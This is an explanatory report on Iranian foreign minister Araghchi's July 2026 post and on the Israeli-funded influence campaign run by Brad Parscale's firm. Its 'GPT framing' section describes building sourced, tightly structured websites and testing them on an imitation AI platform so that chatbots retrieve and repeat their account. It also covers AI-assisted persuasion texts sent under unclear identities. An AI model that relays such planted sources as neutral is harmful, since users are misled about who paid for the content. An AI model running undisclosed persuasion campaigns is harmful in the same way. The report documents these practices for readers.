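# Iranian foreign minister Araghchi's July 2026 accusation that Israel uses US taxpayers' money to silence critics

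## What Araghchi wrote on 17 July 2026 and what prompted it

On Friday 17 July 2026 Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, posted four short sentences on X accusing Israel of manipulating the United States. Iran had been at war with both countries since the end of February. Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, quotes the post in full. "Americans are being warned of foreign influence," Araghchi began. He said Israel was running a large campaign to "bamboozle the US administration" and draw it into "an unwinnable war of choice". Worse still, he wrote, Israel "is using US taxpayer dollars to silence any US critics". He ended by predicting that it "will all soon unravel".

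A war of choice usually means one that a government enters without being forced to by an attack or an imminent threat. Araghchi's charge that Israel bamboozled Washington into such a war could mean that Israel deceived American leaders into starting the war or into staying in it. American forces had been attacking Iran for months, so he could have been referring to the decision in February or to the argument, still going on in July, over whether to end the war. The taxpayer charge is separate. It concerns who pays for Israel's efforts and what happens to dissenters inside the United States, and it could be false even if the charge of deception were true.

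Araghchi gave no figures and named no American whom Israel had silenced. His evidence was a picture, which Shrivastav's report for India's Free Press Journal, *Iran FM Seyed Abbas Araghchi Accuses Israel Of Influencing US Policy*, describes as a screenshot of a TIME magazine article headlined "Trump's Ex-Campaign Manager Is Running An Israeli Influence Operation Targeting the MAGA Base". The former campaign manager is Brad Parscale. MAGA, short for "Make America Great Again", is the movement that forms Donald Trump's political base.

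The TIME article supports the charge of deception better than the charge about taxpayers' money. According to summaries by the Israeli news site Ynetnews and by Common Dreams, TIME traced money from the Israeli government to Parscale's firm and described payments to American influencers for their posts. Neither summary mentions American public money or anyone the campaign silenced. Araghchi seems to have added both points himself. According to Ynetnews, TIME also reported that Iran, like Russia and China, has run its own online influence operations in the United States, which Araghchi did not mention.

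News outlets emphasized different parts of the post. Press TV, Iran's state English-language broadcaster, led with the war in *Iran says Israeli campaign to steer US into 'unwinnable' war* (2026). Turkey's state agency, Anadolu Ajansı, mentioned the taxpayers in its headline. In the opening summary of its report, *İran Dışişleri Bakanı*, the agency mistranslated "unwinnable" as "endless", though it translated the word correctly further down.

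Araghchi is a career diplomat who became foreign minister in August 2024. He had earlier been one of Iran's senior negotiators for the 2015 nuclear agreement, under which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The speaker of parliament, Mohammad Baqer Qalibaf, rather than Araghchi, headed the Iranian team in the 2026 talks.

### Brad Parscale and the Foreign Agents Registration Act

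Parscale was senior adviser for data and digital operations on Trump's 2016 presidential campaign, according to Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel* (2025), and then managed the 2020 campaign for more than two years, until Bill Stepien replaced him. He has since become chief strategy officer of Salem Media, which hosts well-known conservative broadcasters and podcasters. Ynetnews reports that by July 2026 he was no longer in regular contact with Trump, though he kept ties to the family.

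Brad Parscale's firm, Clock Tower X, registered as an agent working for Israel on 18 September 2025, more than five months before the war with Iran began, according to the filing cited by The Forward, an American Jewish newspaper. The advertising company Havas had hired the firm on Israel's behalf, initially for $1.5 million a month. The stated purpose was a nationwide campaign "to combat anti-Semitism", according to filings quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Brad Parscale pushes back on Vance’s claim of Israeli influence campaign*.

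Clock Tower X had to register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), a 1938 law that covers people who do political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign government or other foreign client. They must register with the Department of Justice, submit their contracts, and regularly report what they did, received and spent. They must also file copies of the material they send to the public and label it so readers can see whom it was distributed for. FARA allows a foreign government to pay Americans to argue its case if they disclose the arrangement, but an agent who wilfully conceals it commits a crime.

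One example of such disclosure is a May 2026 filing in which Clock Tower X (2026) sent the Department of Justice copies of its material, including a 22 April email from a sender called "The Truth about Iran". According to a label in the same filing, Clock Tower X distributes the material "on behalf of the State of Israel" and the department holds further information, so anyone who read the label could find out who was paying.

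Parscale's work was only partly secret, though Anadolu Ajansı described it as a secret operation. The contract had been on the public record for almost ten months when TIME's article came out. The filings disclosed less about how the influencers worked, so TIME relied on three people familiar with the campaign, who described private group chats and suggested wording for posts.

### The war and the June memorandum

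The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, according to a report by the US government-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, which Iran Herald republished as *Is The Deal With Washington Fracturing Irans Elite Consensus*. About a month later, Trump assured Americans on television that the United States would achieve its objectives "very shortly" and that "the hard part is done", as Price, Tucker and Binkley (2026) recall in *Trump uses primetime address to the nation to once again raise doubts* for the Associated Press. Negotiations continued during the war. Vice President JD Vance arrived in Islamabad for talks with Iranian officials on 11 April, according to a photograph caption in The Jerusalem Post. On 17 June the two sides agreed to a temporary ceasefire in a memorandum of understanding, which is usually less binding than a treaty.

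The June memorandum ran into trouble immediately. Fighting between Israel and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group allied with Iran, forced Vance to postpone a trip to Switzerland for further talks on 19 June, according to Blaze Media's *JD Vance minces no words with BlazeTV host Allie Beth Stuckey* (2026). He made the trip later that month. According to Reuters (2026), critics in the United States and Israel objected that the deal did not curb Iran's missile programme, offered no clear path to dismantling its nuclear facilities, and constrained Israel. The American radio programme On the Media ran a segment on Israeli press coverage describing the deal as a "catastrophic capitulation" (*J.D. Vance*).

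The deal divided Tehran too. On 29 June, 63 of the 88 members of the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that oversees Iran's supreme leader, urged the negotiators to hold to the leader's "red lines". Within hours, the assembly's secretariat said the statement was not its official position. The next day, state television cut off a recorded interview with Qalibaf mid-answer as he discussed the release of frozen Iranian assets under the memorandum. Hardliners believed Iran should never have negotiated, while more moderate figures, including many conservatives, thought the deal favoured Iran. Mojtaba Khamenei had become supreme leader only months earlier, and analysts who spoke to Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty doubted that he could yet impose discipline as his father, Ali Khamenei, had done.

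This may help to explain why Araghchi focused his criticism on Israel. Saying that Israel had tricked Washington into the war would let Iran keep dealing with Trump, and let Trump leave the war without admitting to a mistake of his own. Hardliners in Iran would also have little reason to object to criticism of Israel. This is an inference from Araghchi's situation, since he gave no reasons in the post.

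Araghchi called the war unwinnable a month after a ceasefire that had not stopped the fighting. By mid-July it was unclear how much of that ceasefire survived. Price and colleagues wrote on the night of 16 July that the war had "dragged on" and that strikes between the United States and Iran had intensified that week. On the same day Reuters still referred to a deal to end the war, while Deseret News (2026), a Utah newspaper, wrote of a "failed agreement". Deseret News also wrote that Trump had put Vance in charge of negotiations, but the Washington Examiner wrote that Vance had led them only "until recently".

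### From TIME's article to the Wall Street Journal's

TIME published its article on the evening of Monday 13 July, going by Raw Story's *Rattled White House fears ex-aide took millions for op* (2026). Ynetnews and Anadolu Ajansı date it to Tuesday the 14th, which it already was in Israel and Turkey. The article's main news was that officials in Trump's own administration had come to suspect the campaign of working against the president; filings had already disclosed that Israel was paying Parscale. After the June memorandum, a senior official had noticed several MAGA influencers posting nearly identical criticism of it. Parscale told the magazine that he had never taken part in any effort to undermine Trump.

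Two days later, Vance made the complaint under his own name. In an episode of Joe Rogan's podcast posted on Wednesday 15 July, he said that some members of the Israeli government had tried to turn American opinion against the deal with Iran, and he recommended the TIME article to listeners. He may have recorded the interview a day earlier, since a photograph in Deseret News shows his motorcade on Tuesday leaving a gym in Austin, Texas, associated with Rogan's fitness brand. Parscale rejected the accusation in a statement to the Washington Examiner on Thursday morning.

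That evening, 16 July, Trump gave a speech from the White House, *Address to the Nation on Election Security* (Trump, 2026). He announced the release of classified documents that he claimed showed China had illicitly acquired 220 million American voter files over several years, starting in the 2020 election cycle. He said members of the intelligence agencies had covered this up, and he called on Congress to pass a bill requiring voters to show photo identification and proof of citizenship. ABC, NBC and CNN chose not to carry the speech live on their main channels, and Trump accused them of being part of a plot.

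Trump's case had serious weaknesses. US intelligence agencies had concluded that Beijing did not try to influence the outcome of the 2020 election, as Axios' *Trump alleges vast conspiracy to commit and cover up election fraud* (2026) points out. The Miller Center, the University of Virginia institute that published the transcript of Trump's speech, notes that most state voter registration files are publicly available anyway. China rejected the claim, according to Ali and Rahn's *Donald Trump accuses China of meddling in US elections* (2026), published by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle.

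Trump's speech gave Araghchi an opening, whether or not its claims were sound. Trump read out what he said was CIA reporting that the Chinese government had looked for American journalists critical of him, in order to "pay them large sums of money" for more negative articles. Three days earlier, TIME had described American influencers taking money from an Israeli-funded network, but Trump did not mention Israel. He quoted an intelligence assessment that listed Iran with Russia, China and North Korea among the adversaries able to compromise American election infrastructure. He also said that the United States was "winning big in Iran" and that the public would see the results "very, very shortly", close to what he had promised in April. Araghchi's word "unwinnable" contradicts this, although he may not have had that line in mind.

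Araghchi was answering TIME, whose headline he displayed, and almost certainly Trump as well, though the post does not name Trump's speech. Reporters disagreed about whose warnings of foreign influence he meant in its opening. Common Dreams took them to be Trump's warnings about China, while Anadolu Ajansı took them to be TIME's. Anadolu's reading has some support, because TIME's unnamed officials and then Vance had been warning Americans about a foreign campaign. But that campaign was Israel's, and Araghchi's next words, "How about", make sense as a retort only if the warnings concerned some other country. The timing also supports the link to Trump's speech. Shrivastav quoted the post in a report last updated at 5:51 pm Indian time on Friday, which is 8:21 am in Washington, so Araghchi wrote it within about twelve hours of the speech.

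Araghchi's post appeared on 17 July, a day before the Wall Street Journal published its investigation of the same campaign, *Israel's $50 Million Experiment to Change U.S. Public Opinion*. People often link the two, but the post was not a response to the article, and nothing in its wording refers to the article's findings. The article put the value of Parscale's contract at more than $45 million, Ynetnews reported, and described AI-written text messages that Americans had received from a group called Friends for Peace.

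Neither Araghchi nor his ministry is known to have replied to the Journal. Araghchi later returned to the wider theme in a post on X, saying that Israel's staunch supporters were no longer shy about claiming to control American foreign policy. Iranian state broadcaster Press TV reported the post on 21 September in *Israel lobby no longer shy about its grip on US policy* (2026).

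## The Israeli-funded campaign that TIME and the Wall Street Journal described

Clock Tower X's own FARA filings document most of the campaign's money and its websites. Evidence about the paid influencers comes mainly from anonymous sources who spoke to TIME. TIME's most serious allegation, that the campaign attacked Trump's deal with Iran, also came from anonymous officials, although Vance then repeated it in public.

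### The contract and its cost

Parscale's firm signed its contract on 8 September 2025 with Havas Media Germany, the Frankfurt branch of the French advertising group Havas, according to YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan to manipulate* (2026). The contract names the State of Israel as the supervising entity. Havas is the main contractor for a set of Israeli government campaigns in the United States, so Israel pays Havas, which pays Parscale's firm.

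Ynet, summarizing the TIME article, reported that the agreement requires Clock Tower X to produce 100 original pieces of content a month, most of them for younger audiences on YouTube, Instagram, TikTok and podcasts. Axios reported that under the original contract, at least 80% of the content had to suit Generation Z (people born from about the late 1990s to the early 2010s), and paid advertising had to bring at least 50 million impressions a month. An impression is one appearance of an item on a screen, and one person can account for many, so 50 million impressions could mean far fewer than 50 million people.

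An unnamed official at Israel's Foreign Ministry told TIME that the ministry wanted to combat antisemitism and stop young conservatives from drifting away from Israel. Parscale acknowledged to the magazine that keeping their support was one of the goals.

The reported price kept changing because Israel kept extending the work. The first contract was worth $6 million and ran to 31 December 2025, according to Sludge's *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (2025). Reporters often gave the same sum as $1.5 million a month for four months. Filings described in Poulson's *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager* show that the total rose to $9 million in December. By May 2026 Clock Tower X had reported receiving more than $15 million, according to The Intercept's *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government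 Money*.

The largest increase came next. In a contract update dated 2 June, Clock Tower X (2026) gave the Justice Department a schedule of seven monthly payments from Havas, each of $4.5 million, for April to October 2026. This was triple the $1.5 million a month that TIME reported in July, a figure that was already out of date.

YAC News, a small outlet that used an AI model to help research and draft its article, put the whole contract at $46.5 million in October. The filings support that figure, since seven payments of $4.5 million plus the $15 million already received come to $46.5 million. It also fits the Wall Street Journal's "more than $45 million". The total would be $42 million if the $15 million already included the April payment, but this is unlikely because agents report their income under FARA every six months, and Parscale's first six months ended in mid-March.

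Havas agreed to pay Parscale's firm the $46.5 million by the end of October, so the firm could not have received all of it when Araghchi posted. If Havas kept to the schedule, it would have paid about $33 million by the end of July.

Only part of this money went on text messages. The headline of Ynet's *$45 million for AI text messages* (2026) suggests that all of it did, but the article describes a wider campaign. One subcontractor, an AI chatbot company called SparkFire Technologies, handled the texts. The Intercept put payments to SparkFire at $6 million, while the Journal put them at $6.5 million by mid-May, according to Calcalist's *Israel's new influence campaign brings AI into the battle for American opinion*. The higher figure is about two-fifths of what Clock Tower X had received by then and about a seventh of the full contract, although SparkFire may have earned more since.

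Clock Tower X passed $13 million of its first $15 million to other firms. Just under $5 million went to Portman Road Strategies, run by the Republican strategist Mike Shields, for advertising, media placement, polling and consulting. Shields also leads Convergence Media, which employs 14 of the 18 people on Parscale's team. Three Tech, a software company, received almost $500,000. Parscale may have kept more than the remaining $2 million, because The Intercept found that at least one of the firms receiving Israeli money, the AI company Eyesover, was also his.

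Ynet, citing the Journal's investigation, reported that Israel hired at least six companies for this kind of work in the United States within a year. One of the others, Show Faith by Works, promised a very large advertising campaign aimed at Christians, and another, Piro Inc., ran a think tank that published reports written largely by AI. Their fees are separate from Parscale's $46.5 million. Nick Cleveland-Stout studies foreign influence at the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a less interventionist American foreign policy. He said Israel was on track to spend more than any other country on influence work disclosed to the US government.

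### AI-written text messages

Americans began receiving the texts in November 2025. Responsible Statecraft, the Quincy Institute's online magazine, published the first report on them, *Mysterious 'peace' groups are sending Americans pro-Israel texts*. The magazine obtained dozens of examples from California, Florida, Texas, Wisconsin and elsewhere.

Conversations began with a message from an unfamiliar number. The senders gave a first name, such as Emma, Sarah or John, and the name of a group, usually Friends for Peace. Jessica, a mother in Alabama who was sceptical of American ties with Israel, heard from "John" on the evening of 7 January. He said the group was gathering views on Israel and asked if she had a moment to chat. Later in 2026 the senders also asked about the war, including how recipients thought peace talks with Iran would "affect global security".

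If the person replied, the sender answered sympathetically and asked another question, often about where the person got their news. Megan Iorio, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, read some of the exchanges for Responsible Statecraft. She noticed that in several of them the sender summarised what the person had just written, then added a question or comment that seemed to come from a prepared list.

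The sender then challenged the person's sources and offered a link. When Jessica said she got much of her news from X, "John" told her that networks of accounts there were posing as civilians in Gaza. He sent her a video from the YouTube channel Allies for Peace, which claimed that bombs, starvation and collapsed buildings in Gaza were "all fabricated content". They exchanged messages for three days. Other people received links to Allyvia, a website about the benefits of the American alliance with Israel.

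The texts served as opinion research as well as persuasion. SparkFire's main product, which it calls the flywheel, sends people personalised messages, analyses their replies and stores the analysis to help choose what to send them next. According to Calcalist, Parscale has said that one aim was to find out what worried people most about Israel, respond to it and report the reactions to Israeli officials.

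Responsible Statecraft could find no real organisation behind the name Friends for Peace. It connected the texts with Parscale because they led to websites and videos that his firm had made and labelled as Israeli. That was good circumstantial evidence, and The Intercept later strengthened it by finding the payments to SparkFire in Clock Tower X's accounts. In March, Clock Tower X also sent the Justice Department a copy of Fact Signal's *A Palestinian Pattern of Backing the Wrong Side* (2026), which has "Friends for Peace" at the foot of the page, along with links to eight of the firm's other websites.

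It is less certain how much of the conversations was automated. A SparkFire spokesperson said human employees took part throughout and communicated directly with recipients. Iorio had acknowledged that people might have been choosing from replies that software suggested, but she concluded that the exchanges were "not genuine conversations with a person" either way.

The Journal put the number of texts in the millions, and its reporter Maggie Severns discussed them in August on the American public radio station WBUR, in *Israel is trying to sway American sentiments through AI-written text messages* (2026). SparkFire claims in its advertising that its messaging has a 45% "conversion rate". In marketing, a conversion can be any action the client wants, such as clicking on a link, but The Intercept took the figure to mean that the company had persuaded almost half of the people it wrote to.

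Most of the recipients interviewed by Responsible Statecraft did not know who was texting them. At first some of the senders said they belonged to "Partners in Peace", the name of an unrelated programme overseen by the National Collegiate Honors Council, which received a stream of calls about the texts. In mid-December the senders switched to Friends for Peace. An anonymous FARA lawyer told the magazine that if Clock Tower X was behind the texts, each conversation should include a clear statement that it was part of an Israeli campaign. In one exchange the sender did acknowledge the support of Clock Tower X "on behalf of the State of Israel". The recipients' uncertainty about who was contacting them is the strongest ground for calling part of the campaign covert, because the public filings were of little use to someone who did not know which company to look up.

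### GPT framing

Parscale's contract also covers chatbots' answers. It calls for "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". GPT is the type of AI model behind ChatGPT. "GPT framing" is not a standard term, but in practice it means publishing web pages in the hope that chatbots will repeat their account of events.

Web pages can influence a chatbot's answers in two ways. Developers train their models on large amounts of web text, so a page may affect what a model learns. Many chatbots can also search the web when someone asks a question and answer from the pages they find, often with links. When the contract first became public, Axios thought the aim was to create training data. The method that Parscale's team later described depends mostly on search.

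According to Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign*, Parscale's firm invests in the company that did the work, Market Brew, which models search engines and AI systems. The team set up nine websites and built an imitation AI platform to test whether it would pick up their content. The platform was most likely to use pages with solid sources, a factual tone and a tight structure. Scott Stouffer, Market Brew's founder, told Axios that nobody can persuade an AI system directly, but that publishers can make their pages easier to retrieve.

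Articles that Clock Tower X filed with the Justice Department follow this pattern closely. The filing that contains Clock Tower X's April email, *This is how we keep America safe* (2026), also contains a Fact Signal article from May, which argues that reports of famine in Gaza spread before there was evidence for them. The article's numbered table of contents, list of "key takeaways" and footnotes make it look like neutral research, but one footnote leads to a document on an Israeli government website and another to HonestReporting, a group that campaigns against what it considers anti-Israel bias in the media.

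The network had grown to at least 11 sites by the time the Washington Examiner published *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*. Econora covers trade between the United States and Israel, Justorium covers law, and Cognitura describes itself as a research and education platform on how radical groups recruit. All the sites carry the label that FARA requires, and Parscale told the newspaper that it had not "uncovered" anything, since his filings disclosed them. But The Intercept pointed out that a chatbot user would have to ask for the sources, open the link and scroll to the bottom of the page to learn that Israel had paid for it.

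The contract was for work against antisemitism, but the sites soon took up the war with Iran. Shaw (2026) reported in *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran*, for Sludge, a news site that covers money in politics, that the sites were publishing a coordinated stream of articles about the war within days of the first strikes. The Washington Examiner counted hundreds of pages in the first weeks, including articles on why the war was necessary and how Iran had provoked it. On 8 June, nine days before the June memorandum, Justorium published Clock Tower X's *Israel Had No Choice* (2026), a defence of an Israeli attack on military targets in Iran. The filings support part of what Araghchi wrote, that Israel was paying to make the case for the war to Americans, but they do not show that the articles reached anyone in the administration.

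There is also little evidence that the sites reached chatbot users. Parscale's team told Axios that popular AI systems were using information from the sites, but would not release any data. When Axios ran a ChatGPT search about Israel and Hamas using language from one of the sites, the answer cited none of them. The Washington Examiner could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite the network either.

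A later test, which the news site Drop Site published on 28 July, did find a citation. Perplexity, an AI search engine, was asked whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States. It answered yes, with Allyvia as its top source, and did not indicate that a foreign government had paid for the site, YAC News reported.

That does not establish how often it works. Chatbots can answer the same question differently on different days, and they may use different search tools. The tests also covered only citations, so they would have missed any influence through training data. But Perplexity might have answered yes even without finding Allyvia.

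### Paid influencers and the June memorandum

Three unnamed sources told TIME that the group chats, which suggested wording for posts on X, Instagram and TikTok, were part of a network of firms that Parscale owned, had created or oversaw. The network paid the influencers based on how many people saw a post and how many reacted to it, according to the passage of the article quoted by Common Dreams.

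Payment by reach rewards whatever spreads, so influencers paid this way have a reason to post about the most heated argument of the day, even if nobody has asked them to.

One influencer, Eyal Yakoby, who posts on X, told TIME on the record that he had accepted money to combat antisemitism online but had never taken any to promote views he did not already hold. He called the arrangement "more like a collaboration" than having an agency. His statement confirms that some influencers were paid, but it does not confirm the suggested wording and contains nothing about Iran.

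The filings reveal less about the influencers than about the websites. The recipients that The Intercept listed from Clock Tower X's accounts were all companies, and an influencer paid by one of them would not necessarily be named. Several organisations made a similar complaint about Israel's other influencer contract in a statement published by The American Conservative. They asked the Justice Department to make Bridges Partners, a separate firm working for Israel's Foreign Ministry, disclose the names and contracts of every influencer it paid.

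TIME's central allegation is about nearly identical posts that several MAGA influencers wrote against the June memorandum. The senior American official who noticed the posts reviewed them and concluded that they appeared coordinated rather than entirely spontaneous. A senior intelligence official told the magazine that influencers paid by a foreign country were trying to "build momentum to change the President's view", or the views of people around him.

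If this is right, Israel was paying Americans to turn Trump's supporters against his attempt to end the war. That would fit Araghchi's charge of manipulation much better than a website praising the alliance does. Parscale denied any involvement.

TIME had sources for a network that suggested wording to influencers, and a source for a set of posts with similar wording. Connecting the two would require a message from one of the group chats telling influencers to attack the memorandum, or evidence of payment for a post that did so. Ynet and Common Dreams mention neither in their summaries of the article. Influencers can also publish similar posts without any payment from Parscale, by copying one another or taking their arguments from the same politician or lobby group.

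One of the filed articles, from March on Paxpoint, another of the websites, praised Trump's openness to diplomacy and blamed Iran for rejecting it. But Clock Tower X would have been unwise to criticise the president in material that it had to send to his Justice Department, so the filed articles reveal little about the private chats. The officials' suspicion is plausible, given how the network reportedly worked, but nobody has publicly proved it.

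### Salem Media's part

Ynet, citing the Journal's article, reported that Parscale's original contract called for Israel's messages to appear on Salem Media, where he was an executive, and on aligned channels. Salem's hosts include Hugh Hewitt, Scott Jennings and Lara Trump, the president's daughter-in-law. Ashley Evdokimo, Salem's vice president for communications, also worked for Israel and registered as a foreign agent for it in October 2025.

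The only known payments were for advertising. Clock Tower X paid more than $500,000 to Salem Media Representatives, a Salem subsidiary. Salem and Parscale said the money bought online adverts and that they did not pay hosts to say anything specific about Israel. David Santrella, Salem's chief executive, said the hosts expressed their own views and did not read scripts from outside groups.

The accounts are consistent with what Salem said, and no host is known to have taken Israeli money for an opinion. But the contract called for more than adverts, and an executive can affect what a network covers without paying its presenters, although it is not known whether Parscale ever did so.

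### The campaign after July 2026

Clock Tower X continued its work after the publicity in July. It kept sending copies of its material to the Justice Department, about once every two days in the second half of the month, according to the department's list of filings. Three more people filed registration forms to work for the firm on 31 July, two weeks after the TIME article. On 9 August the firm filed its *Stand Together for Truth* (2026), which asks supporters to share a video and to answer "biased narratives" about Israel calmly in everyday conversation.

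By then, Israeli officials had told TIME they were unhappy with the results, and one said they were "pissed at Brad Parscale". They had nevertheless tripled his monthly budget in the spring. The last payment on the June schedule covers October 2026, and it is unclear whether Israel has extended the contract since.

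## Iran's case against Israel, and Iran's own propaganda

Araghchi's July post condensed an argument that Iranian officials had been making since 2025. The strongest version starts with who gains from the war. Israel wants to weaken a nearby enemy that supports Hezbollah, while the United States, in Tehran's account, loses soldiers and pays more for petrol and weapons in a kind of war that Americans had voted against. Iran concludes that Israel had to talk Washington into fighting and paid Americans to help. To support the claim about payments, Iran can now cite American sources: Parscale's filings with the Justice Department, TIME's interviews with officials, and a complaint by Trump's vice president.

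Some Americans had reached a similar view independently of Iran. In March 2026, Stephen Walt, a professor of international affairs at Harvard, wrote in *The Israel Lobby’s Responsibility for the Iran War* that advocates of the "special relationship" with Israel had played a special role (Walt, 2026).

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the United States would not have fought without being talked into it. Washington had quarrelled with Iran over its nuclear programme for decades before Israel hired Parscale, and Israel's payments for persuasion don't establish that the persuasion worked.

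Iranian officials also disagreed about what followed from the argument. Esmaeil Baghaei, the Foreign Ministry's spokesman, said that Israel's instigation and miscalculations had pulled the United States into the war. But he added that "no one can trust US diplomacy anymore", Asianet Newsable reported. Araghchi usually presented the Americans as people Israel had fooled and Iran could still do business with.

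### Araghchi's posts and articles, 2025–2026

Araghchi was criticising Israel's paid publicity long before TIME wrote about it. Iran Daily's *Araghchi raps Israel’s social media push to sway US public opinion*, from autumn 2025, backed his criticism with figures from FARA filings. The newspaper, which belongs to Iran's state news agency, said Israel's contractor Bridges Partners had reportedly paid influencers up to $7,000 a post. It took its figure for the campaign's budget, $900,000, from Responsible Statecraft, so Iran was already using American reporting to make its case.

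That autumn he also told Trump that "Americans are tired of fighting Israel's endless wars", according to Iran Daily's *Araghchi to Trump*. Israel had attacked Iran in June 2025, and the United States had joined the twelve-day war that followed. In December, Araghchi argued in a Guardian article, *You'll never defeat us in Iran, President Trump*, that Netanyahu had achieved his dream of dragging the United States into a confrontation with Iran. Washington could keep "writing blank cheques for Israel with American taxpayer dollars and credibility", he wrote, or help to change the region for the better.

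Early in the second war, Araghchi blamed pro-Israel lobbies for the shedding of American blood and used the phrase "war of choice", according to Kurdistan24's *Iranian Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi Accuses Pro-Israel Lobbies*. In a longer wartime statement reported by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, he said that Netanyahu had finally managed to "dupe" an American administration after decades of failed attempts. He blamed "a small cabal of 'Israel Firsters'" and said "Israel First" always meant "America Last". He put the cost so far at $100 billion and predicted that Americans would soon pay it at petrol stations.

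In the same statement, Araghchi said that the US National Intelligence Council, which draws together the views of America's intelligence agencies, had determined that a war on Iran was "destined to fail". He asked whether Trump's envoys had passed on his own warnings as well. If he described the council's assessment correctly, it was his best evidence that the war was a mistake for Washington, but it concerned the war's prospects, not who had argued for it.

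On 27 March he raised the subject of money again, writing on X that "Netanyahu gambled with American taxpayer dollars and American lives" (reproduced in Libnanews, 2026). He said retired Americans and those close to retirement would pay for it.

Araghchi's complaint about taxpayers changed meaning over seven months. In December he meant American aid to Israel, and in March he meant the cost of the war, both of which are real public spending. In July he applied the same phrase to the silencing of critics, a much more specific claim that needs its own evidence. He may simply have reused a familiar line for a new story.

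Araghchi later returned to the older meaning. On 11 September he thanked Hung Cao, the acting US Navy secretary, for speaking frankly about what Iran had done to the US Fifth Fleet's headquarters in Bahrain. *واکنش عراقچی به اعتراف مقام آمریکایی* (2026), published by Sputnik Iran, the Russian state agency's Persian service, summed up his message in its headline: Americans should not pay for Israel's wars.

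By then he was also citing Netanyahu's own words. On 31 August Araghchi called the Israeli prime minister a "serpent" and said that in Hebrew he "openly crows that he suckered the U.S. Administration" into the war. L'Orient Today's *Araghchi accuses Netanyahu of tricking US into war* (2026) quotes the post, in which Araghchi also wrote that Netanyahu laughed about having influenced America through 1,000 hours of airtime on its television networks. A boast from Netanyahu would be better evidence of Israel's intentions than anything in Parscale's accounts. But when Netanyahu gives an interview on American television, he is persuading viewers openly, they know what his job is, and he doesn't need secret payments to do it.

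### Miriam Adelson and the claim of control

The post that Press TV reported on 21 September was about Miriam Adelson, an Israeli-American billionaire and close ally of Trump. It said that supporters of Israel were no longer shy about claiming to control American policy. Adelson's late husband, the casino owner Sheldon Adelson, founded the Israeli newspaper Israel Hayom. On 22 September, Middle East Monitor's *Araghchi urges Washington to break free from Israeli lobby* (2026) reported that Araghchi wanted Washington to free itself from the lobby and had called Netanyahu a "snake".

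Araghchi had attacked Adelson before. According to Israel National News, Israel Hayom published an article in February, shortly before the war, claiming that Iran had deceived Trump by secretly executing thousands of people. Araghchi posted a screenshot of it and called the newspaper Adelson's "mouthpiece". He also wrote that even the US president had acknowledged "where her primary loyalties lie", The Jerusalem Post reported. His July post was also built around a screenshot, but of an article he wanted readers to believe.

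The Adelson posts make a different accusation from the one in July. Parscale's firm works for a foreign government and has to register. Adelson is an American citizen, and she does not become an agent of Israel by holding strong views about it or by owning a newspaper. (Critics of such posts also hear in them an old antisemitic charge of divided loyalty.)

The claims of deception and control also fit together poorly. If Israel's friends controlled American policy, Netanyahu would have had no need to trick anyone. And in 2026 Washington did things that the Israeli government disliked, such as signing the June memorandum. That is much harder to reconcile with control than with deception, because people who have been fooled can change their minds.

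### Why he writes for taxpayers and Trump's supporters

Araghchi publicly expresses concern for American pensioners, which few foreign ministers do. He does so in English, on an American platform, with phrases that Americans already use against one another. "America Last" reverses Trump's slogan "America First". "Israel Firster" is an American insult for someone who puts Israel's interests above those of the United States, and Trump himself used to campaign against "endless wars".

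He has not explained this choice, but he probably made it because Trump can ignore Iranian opinion and most of his Democratic opponents, but needs the voters who believed his promises about foreign wars. Those voters may distrust Iran and still resent paying for a war. By talking about taxes and petrol prices, Araghchi can appeal to principles they already hold, which he could not have done by defending Iran's missile programme or citing international law.

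The theme also works outside Trump's movement. In *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars*, researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describe how suspicious accounts spread Iranian narratives on Bluesky, a social network popular with American liberals, during the first month of the war. The accounts posted like bots, jumped quickly from one topic to another and linked to Iranian websites that the Justice Department had flagged. The researchers considered them consistent with earlier Iranian activity but could not definitively attribute them to Iran. Araghchi posts under his own name, so his readers can allow for his motives.

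### How state media reported the July post

State media in Iran, Russia and Turkey reported the post on the day it appeared. Russian outlets published versions in Spanish, Arabic and Turkish within 52 minutes of one another, but they did not all report the same accusation.

Press TV's headline included the "unwinnable" war and the prediction that the campaign would "soon unravel". Neither the headline nor the summary mentioned taxpayers, although the article's keywords included "taxpayer". Press TV also replaced "bamboozle" with the milder "steer" and "push", so someone who read only the headline and summary would have seen Israel accused of pressing Washington but not of deceiving it.

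RT, Russia's state-funded international broadcaster, named TIME and linked to its article. RT en Español's *Irán acusa a Israel de arrastrar a EE.UU. a "una guerra* (2026) repeated Araghchi's claims about deception and an unwinnable war but left out those about taxpayers' money and silenced critics. The omitted claims were the two for which the TIME article offered no support, though the editors may not have cut them for that reason. RT also dropped Araghchi's "How about" retort, and in its version Americans were being warned about Israeli influence. It added that Trump had declared the truce over the week before and that the United States had since restored its blockade of Iranian ports.

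Sputnik Arabic's *وزير الخارجية الإيراني* (2026) used Araghchi's prediction as its headline but made it more definite. He had written that it would all unravel, which the headline changed to Israel's influence in America soon being exposed. In the summary, his "unwinnable war of choice" became a "voluntary, futile war".

In Turkish-language coverage, Anadolu Ajansı and Sputnik Türkiye's *Arakçi* (2026) both put the taxpayers in the headline, named TIME, and used largely the same text, including the mistranslation of "unwinnable" as "endless". One newsroom evidently copied the other, or both worked from the same source text. Sputnik toned down a few phrases. For example, Anadolu wrote that the campaign hid behind a "mask" of fighting antisemitism, while Sputnik wrote only that fighting antisemitism was the campaign's stated reason.

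The Turkish reports also made TIME's article sound more conclusive than it was. American officials had told the magazine that they suspected a link between Parscale's network and the posts attacking the June memorandum, but Anadolu reported that the officials had established that the digital traces led to his network.

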